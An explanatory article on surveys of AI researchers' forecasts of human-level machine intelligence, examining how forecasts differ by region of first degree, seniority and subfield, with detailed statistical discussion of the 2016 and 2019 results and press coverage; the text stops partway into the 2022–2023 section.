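# How AI researchers' forecasts of human-level AI differ by region, seniority and subfield

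## How the surveys ask for forecasts and compare groups

Surveys ask artificial intelligence (AI) researchers when machines will match people at every kind of work. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, counted 19 such surveys, the earliest from 1972. Most attention goes to the forecast for the field as a whole, but the larger surveys since 2016 also include data on where respondents studied, how long they had been in research and who employed them, so forecasts can be compared between groups. In the best-known comparison, from 2016, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI about 44 years sooner than those who had taken theirs in North America.

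Four surveys supply most of the evidence. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys with outside collaborators. Zhang's team, several of whom worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, ran the 2019 survey. Each survey's organisers emailed people who had recently published at leading venues, mainly the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018) and ICML.

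| Survey | When it ran | Whom the organisers contacted | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May–June 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML 2015 | 352 | 21% |
| 2019 | September–October 2019, with a corrected form for some in March 2020 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML 2018 | 524 | 20% |
| 2022 | June–August 2022 | A random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML 2021 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | October 2023 | Authors of 2022 papers at NeurIPS, ICML and four further venues | 2,778 | 15% |

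*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reported the 2016 results. AI Impacts first published the 2022 results on a web page, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). A journal article, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), then reported them together with the 2023 results.

Only some of the people who responded to each survey gave a usable forecast of human-level AI. AI Impacts gave each person a random subset of the questions to keep the questionnaires short, and some people skipped questions or gave garbled answers. That leaves 259 forecasts in 2016, 289 in 2019, 461 in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023. Splitting the 259 people from 2016 by region leaves a few dozen in each group.

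Around four in five of the people contacted never replied. In 2016 and 2023, the organisers offered payment and kept the invitation vague about the content so that replies wouldn't come mainly from people with strong views. They also compared respondents with non-respondents on public facts such as citations and region. This comparison can show that a sample has too few senior people, but not whether the senior people who answered think like those who didn't.

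### What counts as human-level

In all three of its surveys, AI Impacts defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and consider whether the machines could exist, regardless of whether anyone adopts them. They also had to assume that science continues without major disruption. Because the definition covers every task, a machine that beat people at 95% of tasks would not qualify.

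For their main sample in 2019, Zhang and colleagues loosened the definition. Their "human-level" machines must do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, with no requirement on cost. Such machines should arrive sooner than HLMI, yet the overall forecast hardly moved. The 50% year, by which a forecast gives the event a 50% chance, was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in both 2019 and 2022, and 2047 in 2023. The change of wording makes it risky to compare the 2019 dates with those from the other surveys, but groups within the 2019 sample can still be compared because all its members read the same text.

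AI Impacts also asked a smaller set of respondents about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that someone could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than people. Respondents put FAOL far later than HLMI, though it ought to arrive at about the same time or earlier, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. In 2023 the 50% year was 2116 for FAOL and 2047 for HLMI, and the gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

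Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ, but they point to two differences in presentation. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without disruption. The FAOL question came after several others about particular jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher, and an occupation the respondent expected to be among the last automated. The gap between the two forecasts is larger than the 44-year gap between Asia and North America, so comparing groups is meaningful only if both answered the same question.

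### Two framings of one question

The surveys ask for forecasts in two ways. For example, an invented researcher, Ana, might think HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, a 50% chance within 30 and a 90% chance within 70. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the survey gives her the chances 10%, 50% and 90%, and she fills in 10, 30 and 70 years. In the fixed-years framing, it gives her the years and she fills in the chances. For HLMI the years are 10, 20 and 40, so if Ana is consistent, she answers something like 10%, 30% and 65%. The other questions use 10, 20 and 50 years; the 40 was a mistake in 2016 that AI Impacts kept for consistency.

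Survey respondents, at least as groups, give later forecasts when asked for the chance of HLMI by a given year than when asked for the year when that chance reaches a given level. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) found that the median person asked when the chance would reach 50% said 40 years, while the median person asked for the chance within 40 years said 30%. Every later survey found the same pattern. In 2023, the 50% date was 17 years away when respondents were given probabilities and 34 years away when they were given years.

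Nobody has established which framing gives better forecasts, so the organisers randomly assign each person one framing and combine the answers. Random assignment should spread the framings evenly across regions, age groups and employers, but the split may not be exactly even in a group of sixty people. A group that happened to get more of the fixed-years questions would look slightly more sceptical than it is, so the 2016 and 2019 analysts included framing as a factor in their regressions.

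### From three answers to a group's 50% year

Three points are not yet a forecast for every year, so the analysts draw a smooth curve through them. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero, rise, and level off towards 100%. Two numbers fix the curve: the shape, which governs how it bends, and the scale, which stretches it along the time axis. A computer tries out values until the curve passes as close as possible to the respondent's three points, judged by the squared misses. For Ana a shape of 2 and a scale of 18 do well. Her chance of HLMI within *t* years is then

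1 − (1 + *t*/18) · e^(−*t*/18),

which gives 11% at 10 years, 50% at 30 and 90% at 70.

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the analysts took the mean of all the individual probabilities for each future year. The resulting curve is the group's aggregate forecast, and the group's 50% year is where the curve crosses 50%. Suppose Ana's curve reaches 50% at 30 years, and her colleague Ben's curve is hers stretched threefold, so it reaches 50% at 90 years. At 50 years, Ana's curve is at about 77% and Ben's is at about 24%. Their average is about 50%, so the pair's 50% year is about 50 years ahead, 10 years earlier than the midpoint of their individual 50% years.

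Zhang and colleagues instead took the median shape and the median scale across the group and drew one curve from those. For Ana and Ben this gives 60 years, where averaging the probabilities gives 50. In practice the choice mattered less for the overall date. The two methods gave very similar 50% years for the 2019 respondents, and reanalyzing the 2016 data with medians moved that survey's date only from 2061 to 2058. Extreme answers affect medians less, which matters more when a group is small.

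Extreme answers are common in this field, and some people write "never". In 2023 the analysts entered that as 100 million years, which effectively gives the person a probability of zero over any relevant period. If a quarter of a group answers this way, the other three quarters must average 67% before the group reaches 50%. A gap between regions in the year they reach 50% can therefore come from a general difference of opinion or from a larger minority of firm sceptics in one region, and readers can't tell which from that year alone.

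The published curves often come with a 95% confidence band. To calculate it, analysts draw respondents at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, and recompute the group curve, repeating this thousands of times. The band covers the middle 95% of the results. It shows how much the average might have differed if other researchers had been sampled. Individual researchers' opinions vary far more widely than the band, and a larger sample does not reduce that variation.

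### How respondents are sorted

Region means the region where a respondent took their first degree. For the 2016 survey, the organisers looked this up in public sources such as academic websites and LinkedIn profiles, and used it as a proxy for country of origin. In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked respondents directly.

Zhang and colleagues warn that using the region of a person's first degree as a proxy for nationality may misclassify up to 20% of people. It is an even weaker guide to where people work now. In the 2019 survey, 39% of respondents with a known first degree had taken it in Asia, but only 12% of respondents worked there. Findings about "Asian" forecasts therefore largely describe people who left Asia for a doctorate or a job. The regions also differ between surveys. The 2016 analysts kept the Middle East separate, but the 2022 questionnaire had no such option, so a graduate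 of a university in Tehran or Tel Aviv had to pick "Asia" or "Other".

The surveys measure seniority in different ways. The 2016 team counted years since the start of the PhD, and the 2019 team counted years since the first degree. The AI Impacts questionnaires also asked how long people had worked in their main research area. Analysts use citation counts as a rough measure of standing, usually on a logarithmic scale because a few researchers have very large totals. They often divide respondents into quartiles by seniority or citations and draw a forecast curve for each quartile.

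The surveys group respondents by employer as industry, academia or other. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, a total above 100%, presumably because some people did both. For subfield, the surveys usually use the conference where a person published as a stand-in. NeurIPS and ICML are machine-learning conferences, while AAAI and IJCAI, which AI Impacts added in 2023, cover AI more broadly. This measure is crude, since many people publish at several conferences and each conference includes many specialties.

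### Reading a regression

Groups differ in more than one way at once. If the Asian graduates in a sample were also younger than the others, a gap between regions might be due to age. A regression estimates how each factor relates to the forecast while holding the other included factors fixed, but it can only account for factors that were measured.

The 2016 and 2019 teams ran their regressions on the logarithm of each person's 50% year, counted in years ahead. Forecasts range from a few years to many centuries, so without the logarithm a few very long forecasts would dominate the results. The logarithm also means that each coefficient multiplies the forecast instead of adding years to it. With the other factors held fixed, a coefficient of 0.5 multiplies the forecast by e^0.5, or about 1.65, so 40 years becomes 66. A coefficient of −0.5 multiplies it by about 0.61, so 40 years becomes 24.

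In the 2019 regression, the coefficient for the fixed-probabilities framing was −0.570, and the published text describes the forecasts as 57% shorter. They were 43% shorter, because e^(−0.570) is 0.57. Such a coefficient is easy to misread as a percentage change, which is nearly correct for small coefficients but not for the sizes found in these surveys.

For categories such as region, the coefficient compares each group with a baseline that the analyst picks. The baseline was Asia in 2016 and North America in 2019, so a positive coefficient for North America in 2016 and a negative one for Asia in 2019 both mean that North American respondents gave later forecasts than Asian respondents. The ratio from the regression may not match the ratio of two aggregate forecasts, because the regression uses each respondent's 50% year, while the aggregate averages whole curves.

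Each coefficient has a standard error, and the range of about two standard errors either side covers the values that fit the data reasonably well. If that range includes zero, the result is usually called "not significant", which is a weaker claim than "no difference". In the 2016 regression by Grace and colleagues, the coefficient for women was −0.25 with a standard error of 0.39. The range runs from about −1.03 to 0.52, so women's forecasts, other things equal, could have been anywhere from a third as long as men's to two thirds longer. Only about 5% of the respondents were women, too few to show whether their forecasts differed from men's.

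Testing many factors increases the risk of false findings. At the usual 5% threshold, a test has a one-in-twenty chance of flagging a difference when none exists. The fullest model of 2019 had 16 coefficients. If none of those factors mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 56%. Holm's correction reduces this risk by using stricter thresholds. The analyst ranks the p-values (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real difference). The smallest must be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, here 0.0031. The next smallest must be below 0.05 divided by 15, and so on until one fails.

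A strict threshold also excludes some real effects. The 2019 framing coefficient narrowly misses it, with a p-value of roughly 0.0035, yet AI Impacts found the same effect in 2016, 2022 and 2023. A difference that fails the correction in one survey can still be believable if it recurs in new samples.

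## The 2016 survey: researchers who studied in Asia and in North America

In the 2016 survey, respondents with a first degree from Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, by 2046. Those with a first degree from North America gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 74 years, by 2090. Grace and colleagues based these aggregate forecasts on 68 people for Asia and 64 for North America. The forecast curve for the 58 people with a first degree from Europe ran between the two. Only 21 forecasts came from people who had studied elsewhere.

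The overall 50% year of 2061 falls 15 years after the Asian date and 29 years before the North American one. A different mix of nationalities at the 2015 conferences would therefore have shifted it, even with every individual forecast unchanged. Respondents seem not to have known how far apart they were. When AI Impacts asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI will exist, more than half chose "not much".

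Of the 68 Asian forecasts, 36 came from people who had studied in China and 20 from people who had studied in India. Of the 64 North American forecasts, 53 came from graduates of universities in the United States. The 50% year was 28 years ahead for the China group and 76 years ahead for the United States group. That difference of 48 years is slightly wider than the 44 years between the full groups, so combining different countries did not create the gap. The 12 Asian forecasts from people who studied outside China and India are too few to show whether graduates of Japanese or South Korean universities think the same way.

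The 44-year gap is also less exact than it looks. The fixed-years questions about HLMI stopped at 40 years, which covers Asia's 30 years but not North America's 74. For roughly half of the North American respondents, the date therefore depends on how the fitted gamma curve continues after their last answer. Across all regions, the median answers to these questions were 1%, 10% and 30%. A gamma curve through those points reaches 50% after about 60 years, but another family of curves could fit them just as closely and reach 50% at quite a different time.

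### What the regression adds

Grace and colleagues then tested whether region still mattered in a regression that held gender, citations, seniority and question framing fixed. With Asia as the baseline and the three personal characteristics left in words, the fitted equation is

ln(50% year) = 3.65 + 1.05 · (North America) + 0.52 · (Europe) − 0.23 · (Middle East) − 0.27 · (other region) − 0.34 · (fixed probabilities) + terms for gender, citations and seniority.

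Each bracket equals 1 for people it describes and 0 for everyone else. For an Asian graduate, all the region terms are zero, so with the other factors at their reference values, the forecast is e^3.65, or about 38 years. The same calculation gives about 65 years for a comparable European graduate and 110 for a comparable North American. The ratios between these figures matter more here than their absolute values, which need not match the 30 and 74 years above.

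| Region of first degree | Coefficient | Standard error | Forecast as a multiple of Asia's | 95% interval for the multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 1.05 | 0.21 | 2.9 | 1.9 to 4.3 |
| Europe | 0.52 | 0.22 | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Middle East | −0.23 | 0.37 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Other | −0.27 | 0.58 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 2.4 |

North American graduates gave forecasts nearly three times as long as those of Asian graduates who matched them on the other factors. The interval around that multiple is wide, from 1.9 to 4.3. Applied to Asia's 30 years, it would put the North American date 57 to 129 years ahead, a gap of 27 to 99 years. This conversion is rough because it mixes the regression with the averaged curves, but it shows roughly how imprecise the 44-year gap is with a sample of 132 people. The data do rule out a gap of zero, since the North American coefficient is five times its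 standard error and its p-value is zero to five decimal places.

The difference between North America and Asia also remains significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, which Grace and colleagues did not apply. The model has eight coefficients besides the intercept, so Holm's procedure requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.00625, and North America's is well below that. Europe's is the next smallest, at 0.016, which is above its threshold of 0.0071. The difference between Europe and Asia is therefore only a reasonable guess from this survey, whereas the North American difference is solid for this sample.

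Europe falls almost exactly halfway between Asia and North America on the logarithmic scale. Forecasts from researchers who studied in Europe were 1.7 times as long as those from the Asian group, and North American forecasts were 1.7 times as long as European ones. Grace and colleagues did not test the difference between Europe and North America, but the group sizes suggest a standard error of about 0.22, which would make it as well supported as the difference between Asia and Europe. The 2016 result could therefore be described equally well as unusual optimism among researchers who studied in Asia or unusual caution among those who studied in North America. Using Asia as the baseline does not favor either description.

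The Middle East estimate is close to Asia's, but its interval is wide enough to include forecasts less than half as long or 60% longer. About 7% of respondents had studied in the Middle East.

In the 2016 survey, question framing had a coefficient of −0.34, so people asked about fixed years gave forecasts about 1.4 times as long as people asked about fixed probabilities. Even if every North American had been asked about fixed years and every Asian graduate about fixed probabilities, framing alone would have produced a regional ratio of only 1.4. The ratio of 2.9 already allows for framing. Citations and seniority had small coefficients, with standard errors larger than the estimates, so adjusting for them barely changes the regional gap.

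Grace and colleagues used a robust regression, which gives less weight to answers far from the general pattern. A few North Americans who answered "never" or gave dates thousands of years away therefore could not have produced a coefficient of this size, but a larger group of sceptics could have.

The regression does not control for where respondents worked in 2016, whether they worked for a company or a university, where they earned their doctorates, or their subfield of machine learning. If graduates of Asian universities were more common in a subfield whose members were all optimistic, that optimism would appear in the regression as an effect of region.

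Uneven response rates are a smaller concern. People who studied in Asia made up 30.5% of respondents and 34.3% of a random sample of non-respondents, while those who studied in North America made up 25.4% and 22.1%. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Non-response could have created the gap in forecasts only if sceptics ignored the survey more often in one region than in the other, and the vague invitation gave them little reason to do so.

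### Job by job

Grace and colleagues also split by region the answers about the four named jobs and FAOL. The dates are 50% years, counted from 2016.

| Job | Asia | North America | Europe | North America minus Asia | North America divided by Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 10.6 | 13.2 | 0.4 | 1.04 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 20.2 | 18.8 | 10.2 | 2.02 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 41.0 | 46.4 | 9.6 | 1.31 |
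| AI researcher | 109.0 | 123.6 | 80.0 | 14.6 | 1.13 |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 104.2 | 168.6 | 130.8 | 64.4 | 1.62 |

Grace and colleagues note that Asian graduates gave an earlier date than North American graduates in every row. This is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because the same people answered all five questions. If the sample of Asian graduates happened to be optimistic, all five of their dates would be earlier. The published table also has no group sizes, standard errors or statistical tests, and the groups must be smaller than those in the HLMI comparison.

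For truck drivers, the forecasts of Asian and North American graduates were only about five months apart, and European graduates gave the latest forecasts of the three. For retail salespeople, North American forecasts were twice as long as Asian ones, and European forecasts were close to the North American ones. How soon the changes were expected does not seem to explain why Asian and North American graduates agreed more about truck drivers, since Asian graduates put both jobs about ten years away.

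The gap for surgeons was in between, with North American forecasts about a third longer than Asian ones. European forecasts were again the longest, at 46 years, so Europe's middle position on HLMI does not hold for particular jobs.

Europeans gave the earliest forecast for the automation of AI researchers, the respondents' own occupation, at 80 years, compared with 109 for Asian graduates and 124 for North Americans. This difference may not mean much, because answers to this question depended heavily on its framing. According to AI Impacts, the median respondent who was given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of automating AI research 50 years away, while the median respondent who was given years and asked for probabilities put the chance within 50 years at just 10%. For truck drivers, the two framings agreed almost perfectly, at 10 years and at a 50% chance within 10 years.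 The regional table does not adjust for framing, so a few extra Europeans being given probabilities could have moved their AI researcher forecast by decades while hardly changing their truck driver forecast.

The same row has a more direct sign of noise. Asian graduates put the automation of AI researchers at 109 years and the automation of *all* occupations at 104. AI research is an occupation, so machines cannot automate all occupations before they automate that one. Either some respondents contradicted themselves or the curve-fitting introduced the contradiction, so differences of about five years between the longest forecasts in this table are not meaningful.

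Full automation of labour (FAOL) has the widest gap in years, at 64, but the gap is proportionally narrower than for HLMI. North American forecasts for FAOL were 1.6 times as long as Asian ones, against 2.5 times for HLMI. The Asian graduates' 50% forecast more than tripled, from 30 years for HLMI to 104 for FAOL, while the North American one rose from 74 to 169. Asian graduates asked about occupations therefore gave a later date than North Americans asked about tasks, so asking the two groups different questions could make either one look more optimistic.

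These figures are best checked against a later version of the paper, because the first preprint by Grace and colleagues, from May 2017, has the labels for three jobs on the wrong rows. The truck driver figures are beside "retail salesperson", the surgeon figures beside "truck driver" and the retail figures beside "surgeon". These labels make it look as if researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to replace surgeons within ten years and truck drivers only after 31. The preprint's abstract gives 2027 for trucks, 2031 for retail and 2053 for surgery across all respondents, which fits only the corrected labels.

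### The dates that have come due

Counted from 2016, the truck driver forecasts are 2026 for researchers who studied in Asia or North America and 2029 for those who studied in Europe. The forecasts for retail salespeople are 2026 for the Asian group, about 2035 for the European group and 2036 for the North American group.

People still drive trucks and sell things in shops at the end of 2026, but that does not settle either forecast, because the questions were about feasibility, not adoption. A driverless truck on one motorway route or a self-service till would not fulfil the forecasts, since each does only part of a driver's or shop assistant's job. A 50% forecast is not proved wrong when its year passes without the event, since the forecaster thought a later date equally likely.

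The two groups gave almost the same date for truck driving, so that forecast can't show which group was more accurate. The retail forecasts could help a little. If machines become able to do a salesperson's whole job nearer to 2036 than to 2026, the North American and European graduates will have been closer. But retail sales is one occupation out of many, and the outcome would provide little evidence about HLMI.

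### What the researchers claimed and what the press reported

Grace and colleagues called the regional differences "striking" but offered no explanation for them. They cautioned that region of first degree was only a proxy and that many of the Asian respondents had left Asia. In *Some survey results!*, a blog post announcing the results, Katja Grace (2017) described the finding as one about "researchers who studied in Asia", which is what the survey measured. The paper's heading for the result is looser, "Asians Expect HLMI 44 Years Before North Americans".

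Many people repeated the regional comparison. Grace reports on her website that Altmetric, which tracks online attention to research, recorded 137 news stories about the paper and ranked it the 16th most discussed of 2017. AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI* (Expert Survey on Progress in AI) summarised coverage in some two dozen outlets. It listed the difference between Asian and North American estimates among the details they commonly emphasised, along with the 5% chance of a catastrophically bad outcome and the economic effects of automation.

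Retellings of the survey tended to confuse where respondents had studied with where they were. The World Economic Forum's *This is when a robot is going to take your job* (2017) compared "Asian experts" with their North American counterparts and wrote of "respondents in Asia". The difference could just as well have been between two colleagues in the same Californian laboratory, but a reader would naturally take the article to mean that researchers working in Asia disagreed with researchers working in North America.

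Some reports also made the forecasts sound more certain than they were. *Oxford AI Predictions* (Robotics Law Journal, 2017) says North American researchers "expect AI to outperform humans at everything in 74 years", without mentioning that this is the forecast for a 50% chance. It adds that age and expertise "make no difference to the prediction, but origin does". The survey measured years since starting a PhD and citation counts, not age and expertise, and its estimates of their effects were too imprecise to show that neither matters.

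The survey's question about the board game Go concerned a machine that had trained on no more games than a top human player has played. It gave Google DeepMind's AlphaGo as a contrast, with roughly a hundred million practice games against perhaps 50,000 in the lifetime of the champion Lee Sedol. The same article and the news site ScienceAlert both reported that respondents had expected AI to take about 12 years to win at Go, and that AlphaGo then beat the best players almost at once. ScienceAlert inferred that the experts might be a little conservative. If so, that would be a reason to favour the earlier, Asian dates, but AlphaGo's victories did not meet the survey's condition and so were not evidence that the respondents' forecasts were too late.

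ScienceAlert made the strongest claim about causes. It reported that experts in Asia foresaw faster progress than those in North America, and took this as "suggesting culture will affect our ability to predict". Grace and colleagues had not claimed this, and their questionnaire did not measure culture. They had only the region of each person's first degree, which is correlated with many other things, including the kind of training people received and whether they went abroad for a research career.

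## The 2019 survey: the same direction, weaker evidence

In the 2019 survey, respondents with first degrees from Asia again expected HLMI sooner than those with first degrees from North America, but the difference was smaller than in 2016 and the statistical support for it was much weaker. Zhang and colleagues surveyed a similar population and ran a similar regression, so their result is a useful check on the 2016 result, though not a fully independent one, because Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe worked on both surveys.

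### The main sample and the panel

For their main sample, Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 conference authors. Of the 524 who responded, 214 skipped the forecasting questions, 12 gave probabilities that fell for later years, and 2 entered unintelligible text instead of a number. That left 296 people, 289 of whom forecast HLMI.

These 289 respondents answered the looser question about human-level machines. Zhang and colleagues defined its "economically relevant" tasks as those in O*NET, a database of the tasks that make up current occupations. They also extended the longest fixed forecast period from 40 years to 50, so the estimated year by which a sceptical group sees a 50% chance depends less on the fitted curve.

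The team also wrote to all 352 people who had responded in 2016 to see whether they had changed their minds. This panel received the same definition and years as in 2016. Eighty-four people replied, and 49 gave HLMI forecasts that the team could match to their earlier ones. All the regional estimates for 2019 come from the main sample.

In that sample, Zhang and colleagues had 94 forecasts from people who had studied in Asia, 73 from Europe, 67 from North America, 11 from elsewhere and 44 from people whose region they did not know. The comparison between Asia and North America therefore covers 161 people, up from 132 in 2016. Most of the Asian group had again studied in China (41) or India (25), and nearly all of the North American group in the United States (59). The 2019 survey had no separate category for the Middle East. The team may have counted Middle Eastern universities as Asian,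 because 28 of the Asian forecasts came from outside China and India, up from 12 in 2016. If so, the effect was probably small, because the Middle Eastern forecasts in 2016 were close to the Asian ones.

The supplement has a forecast curve for each region, but Zhang and colleagues don't state when each curve reaches 50%, so there are no figures to compare with the 30 and 74 years from 2016. The curves would not be strictly comparable anyway, because the two teams combined individual forecasts differently. The regression gives a better comparison.

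### The regional coefficients

Zhang and colleagues put region into two regressions, both with North America as the baseline. The demographic model includes only region, gender and years since the first degree. The full model adds citations, employer, conference, familiarity with AI safety, question framing, and how good or bad the respondent expected HLMI to be for humanity.

| Region of first degree | Demographic model: coefficient (standard error) | Full model: coefficient (standard error) | Forecast as a multiple of North America's, full model | 95% interval for the multiple |
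|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | −0.472 (0.229) | −0.495 (0.230) | 0.61 | 0.39 to 0.96 |
| Europe | −0.207 (0.273) | −0.160 (0.264) | 0.85 | 0.51 to 1.43 |
| Other | 0.201 (0.658) | 0.178 (0.651) | 1.19 | 0.33 to 4.3 |
| Unknown | 0.013 (0.413) | −0.136 (0.378) | 0.87 | 0.42 to 1.8 |

The Asian coefficients convert as follows:

e^(−0.472) ≈ 0.62, a forecast 38% shorter

e^(−0.495) ≈ 0.61, a forecast 39% shorter

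The intercept of the demographic model is 4.208, so a North American graduate with the other factors at their reference values has a forecast of e^4.208, or about 67 years. A comparable Asian graduate has a forecast of about 42 years. The 95% interval for this difference is wide. In the full model, it runs from 4% to 61% shorter for Asian graduates than for North American ones.

In the body of their paper, Zhang and colleagues write that the Asian forecasts were 49% shorter. That would require a coefficient of about −0.67, which would make the Asian graduate's forecast 34 years instead of 42. They seem to have read the coefficient as a percentage, as they did with question framing, and to have taken it from the wrong model. Their sentence is about the demographic model, where the same misreading would give 47%, but 49% fits the full model's coefficient of −0.495.

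The text and the regression table also disagree about whether region matters in the full model. Zhang and colleagues write that only question framing was a significant predictor there, but their table has a star beside the Asian coefficient, marking a p-value below 0.05. The star is correct, since dividing 0.495 by its standard error of 0.230 gives 2.15, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03. Their statement would be true at a 1% threshold, but in the demographic model they called the Asian coefficient significant with a p-value of about 0.04. Both mismatches are in the June 2022 preprint, whose text overstates the regional gap in one model and omits it from the other.

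The coefficient barely changes between the models. Employer, conference, framing and respondents' views on whether HLMI would be good for humanity therefore do not account for the regional gap in this sample. The 2016 regression included neither employer nor those views. Neither 2019 model includes the region where respondents earned their doctorates or the region where they worked at the time, although the team had collected both.

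The European estimate falls between the other two, as it did in 2016. But its interval includes forecasts half as long as the North American ones and forecasts 43% longer, so the 2019 data cannot show whether Europeans differed from North Americans.

### The warning about multiple comparisons

Zhang and colleagues warn that none of their results would remain significant after Holm's correction, and they ask researchers who cite the results to mention this. They suggest this may be because the variables are poor predictors of HLMI forecasts or because the models have too many parameters for a sample of this size.

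The Asian coefficient is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The demographic model has seven coefficients besides the intercept, so the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0071, and Asia's is 0.04. In the full model, Holm's procedure stops at framing, before reaching Asia. Asia would have needed a p-value below 0.0033, about a tenth of its actual p-value.

Holm's correction is too strict if the question is only whether the 2016 result recurred. The 2016 survey had already identified the difference between Asia and North America and its direction. If there were no real difference, the chance of a statistically significant coefficient in that direction would be 2.5%, however many other factors are in the model. But if someone searches all 16 factors for anything that predicts forecasts, at least one false positive is more likely than not, so a single significant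 coefficient means little.

Even read this way, the 2019 survey alone would not justify a firm claim that Asian and North American graduates differ. With a p-value of 0.03 or 0.04, small choices in the analysis, such as how to treat the 44 people of unknown region, could change whether the result is statistically significant. The survey does add some support to a claim that already had strong evidence from another sample.

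### Whether the gap shrank

In the full 2019 model, North American forecasts are about 1.6 times as long as Asian ones, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.05 to 2.6. For 2016, Grace and colleagues found the same ratio to be 2.9, with an interval of 1.9 to 4.3. The intervals overlap between 1.9 and 2.6, so the lower 2019 estimate may not reflect a real narrowing of the gap.

Two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap a little, so a direct test of the difference between the coefficients is more reliable. That difference is 1.05 − 0.495 = 0.555, with a standard error of √(0.208² + 0.230²), or about 0.31. It is therefore 1.8 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.07), which is only weak evidence that the gap was smaller in 2019.

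Even a real difference between the ratios would not necessarily mean that opinions had converged. AI Impacts cautions that the 2019 team reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI. The new definition no longer required machines to do the last few tasks, or to do everything more cheaply than people. If North American graduates were especially doubtful about either condition, the rewording could have narrowed the gap without anyone changing their mind. There is no direct evidence for this, because nobody has published regional forecasts from respondents who were randomly assigned one definition or the other.

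The two teams also treated extreme answers differently. Grace and colleagues used a regression that gives outliers less weight. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary linear regression with robust standard errors, which adjust the estimate of uncertainty but not the coefficient. If one North American respondent put HLMI 10,000 years away, the logarithm of that forecast would be 9.2, about 5 more than the logarithm of a typical forecast. Spread over 67 people, that answer would raise the North American average by about 0.075, making the group's typical forecast 8% longer. Seven such answers would be enough to produce the whole Asian coefficient.

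Some respondents do give answers this extreme. Among panel members who in 2016 gave a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 47 years and the mean was 453. Such answers could have widened or narrowed the measured gap in 2019, depending on which region gave more of them. They probably also help explain why the standard error was slightly larger in 2019 than in 2016, even though the comparison included more people.

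Each respondent in 2019 also forecast three nearer milestones, such as folding laundry as well as a shop assistant or writing a bestselling novel. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between how early people expected HLMI and how early they expected these milestones (p-values of 0.70 and 0.79 in two versions of the test). A difference over HLMI therefore does not imply a difference over what AI will do in the next decade. This fits the 2016 survey, where Asian and North American graduates gave almost the same answers about truck drivers. With only three milestones per person, though, the test could easily have missed a weak correlation.

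### Who answered twice

The panel followed the same individuals, so it could in principle have shown whether the regional gap was changing. But people who had studied in Asia made up only 14% of the 84 who answered again, or roughly a dozen, compared with 29% of those who did not. The 49 with matched HLMI forecasts must include even fewer Asian graduates. Zhang and colleagues published no regional breakdown of the panel, and one based on so few people would have been nearly worthless.

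The lower share of Asian graduates among respondents was the only significant difference they found when comparing respondents with non-respondents one characteristic at a time, and it remained significant after Holm's correction. Graduates of universities in the United States made up 28% of respondents and 15% of non-respondents, but this difference was not significant after correction. No characteristic was significant in a regression that included them all. This is weak reassurance, because the regression had separate terms for China and for Asia, and for the United States and for North America. Overlapping terms divide one regional pattern among several coefficients and make each less precise.

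The main sample did not lose Asian graduates in the same way. They made up 39% of respondents and 43% of a random sample of non-respondents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also made up 38% of the people with a usable HLMI forecast and a known region.

The panel's 50% year was 2062 in the 2016 answers and 2076 in the 2019 answers, while the main sample's in 2019 was 2060. Only the panel received the stricter definition, but part of the 16-year gap between the two 2019 dates probably comes from region. Among people whose region was known, the Asian share was about 18% in the panel and 38% in the main sample. If the 49 matched people had the same mix as the 84, the regional ratios of 2016 and 2019 imply that this difference alone would make the panel's forecast 9% to 17% longer, or about four to seven years later.

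A shortage of Asian graduates cannot have produced the move from 2062 to 2076, because the same people gave both forecasts. The move was not statistically significant overall, and it depended on how the question was framed. The 22 people who were asked about fixed years lowered their median chance of HLMI within 40 years from 22% to 10%, while the 27 who were asked about fixed probabilities brought their median 50% year slightly closer, from 47 years ahead to 40. Most of these 49 people had studied outside Asia, so even a clear shift among them would have been poor evidence of how Asian graduates' forecasts had changed since 2016.

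## The 2022 and 2023 surveys: whether the regional gap persisted

In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia again expected HLMI sooner than other respondents did. The same was probably true in 2022, but no regional figures for that year have been published. The gap in years was much smaller in 2023 than in 2016, largely because both groups expected HLMI sooner, but it seems to have changed little as a proportion of the forecasts.

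In their October 2025 journal article on both surveys, Grace and colleagues write that in 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI "significantly sooner" than those with one from North America. Readers will probably take "significantly" to mean statistically significant, because the article gives a p-value for the change in the overall forecast just before this. The appendix cited for details has regional results only for 2023.

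### The evidence in print for each year

For 2016, the evidence is the regression in the earlier paper, where the North American coefficient was five times its standard error.

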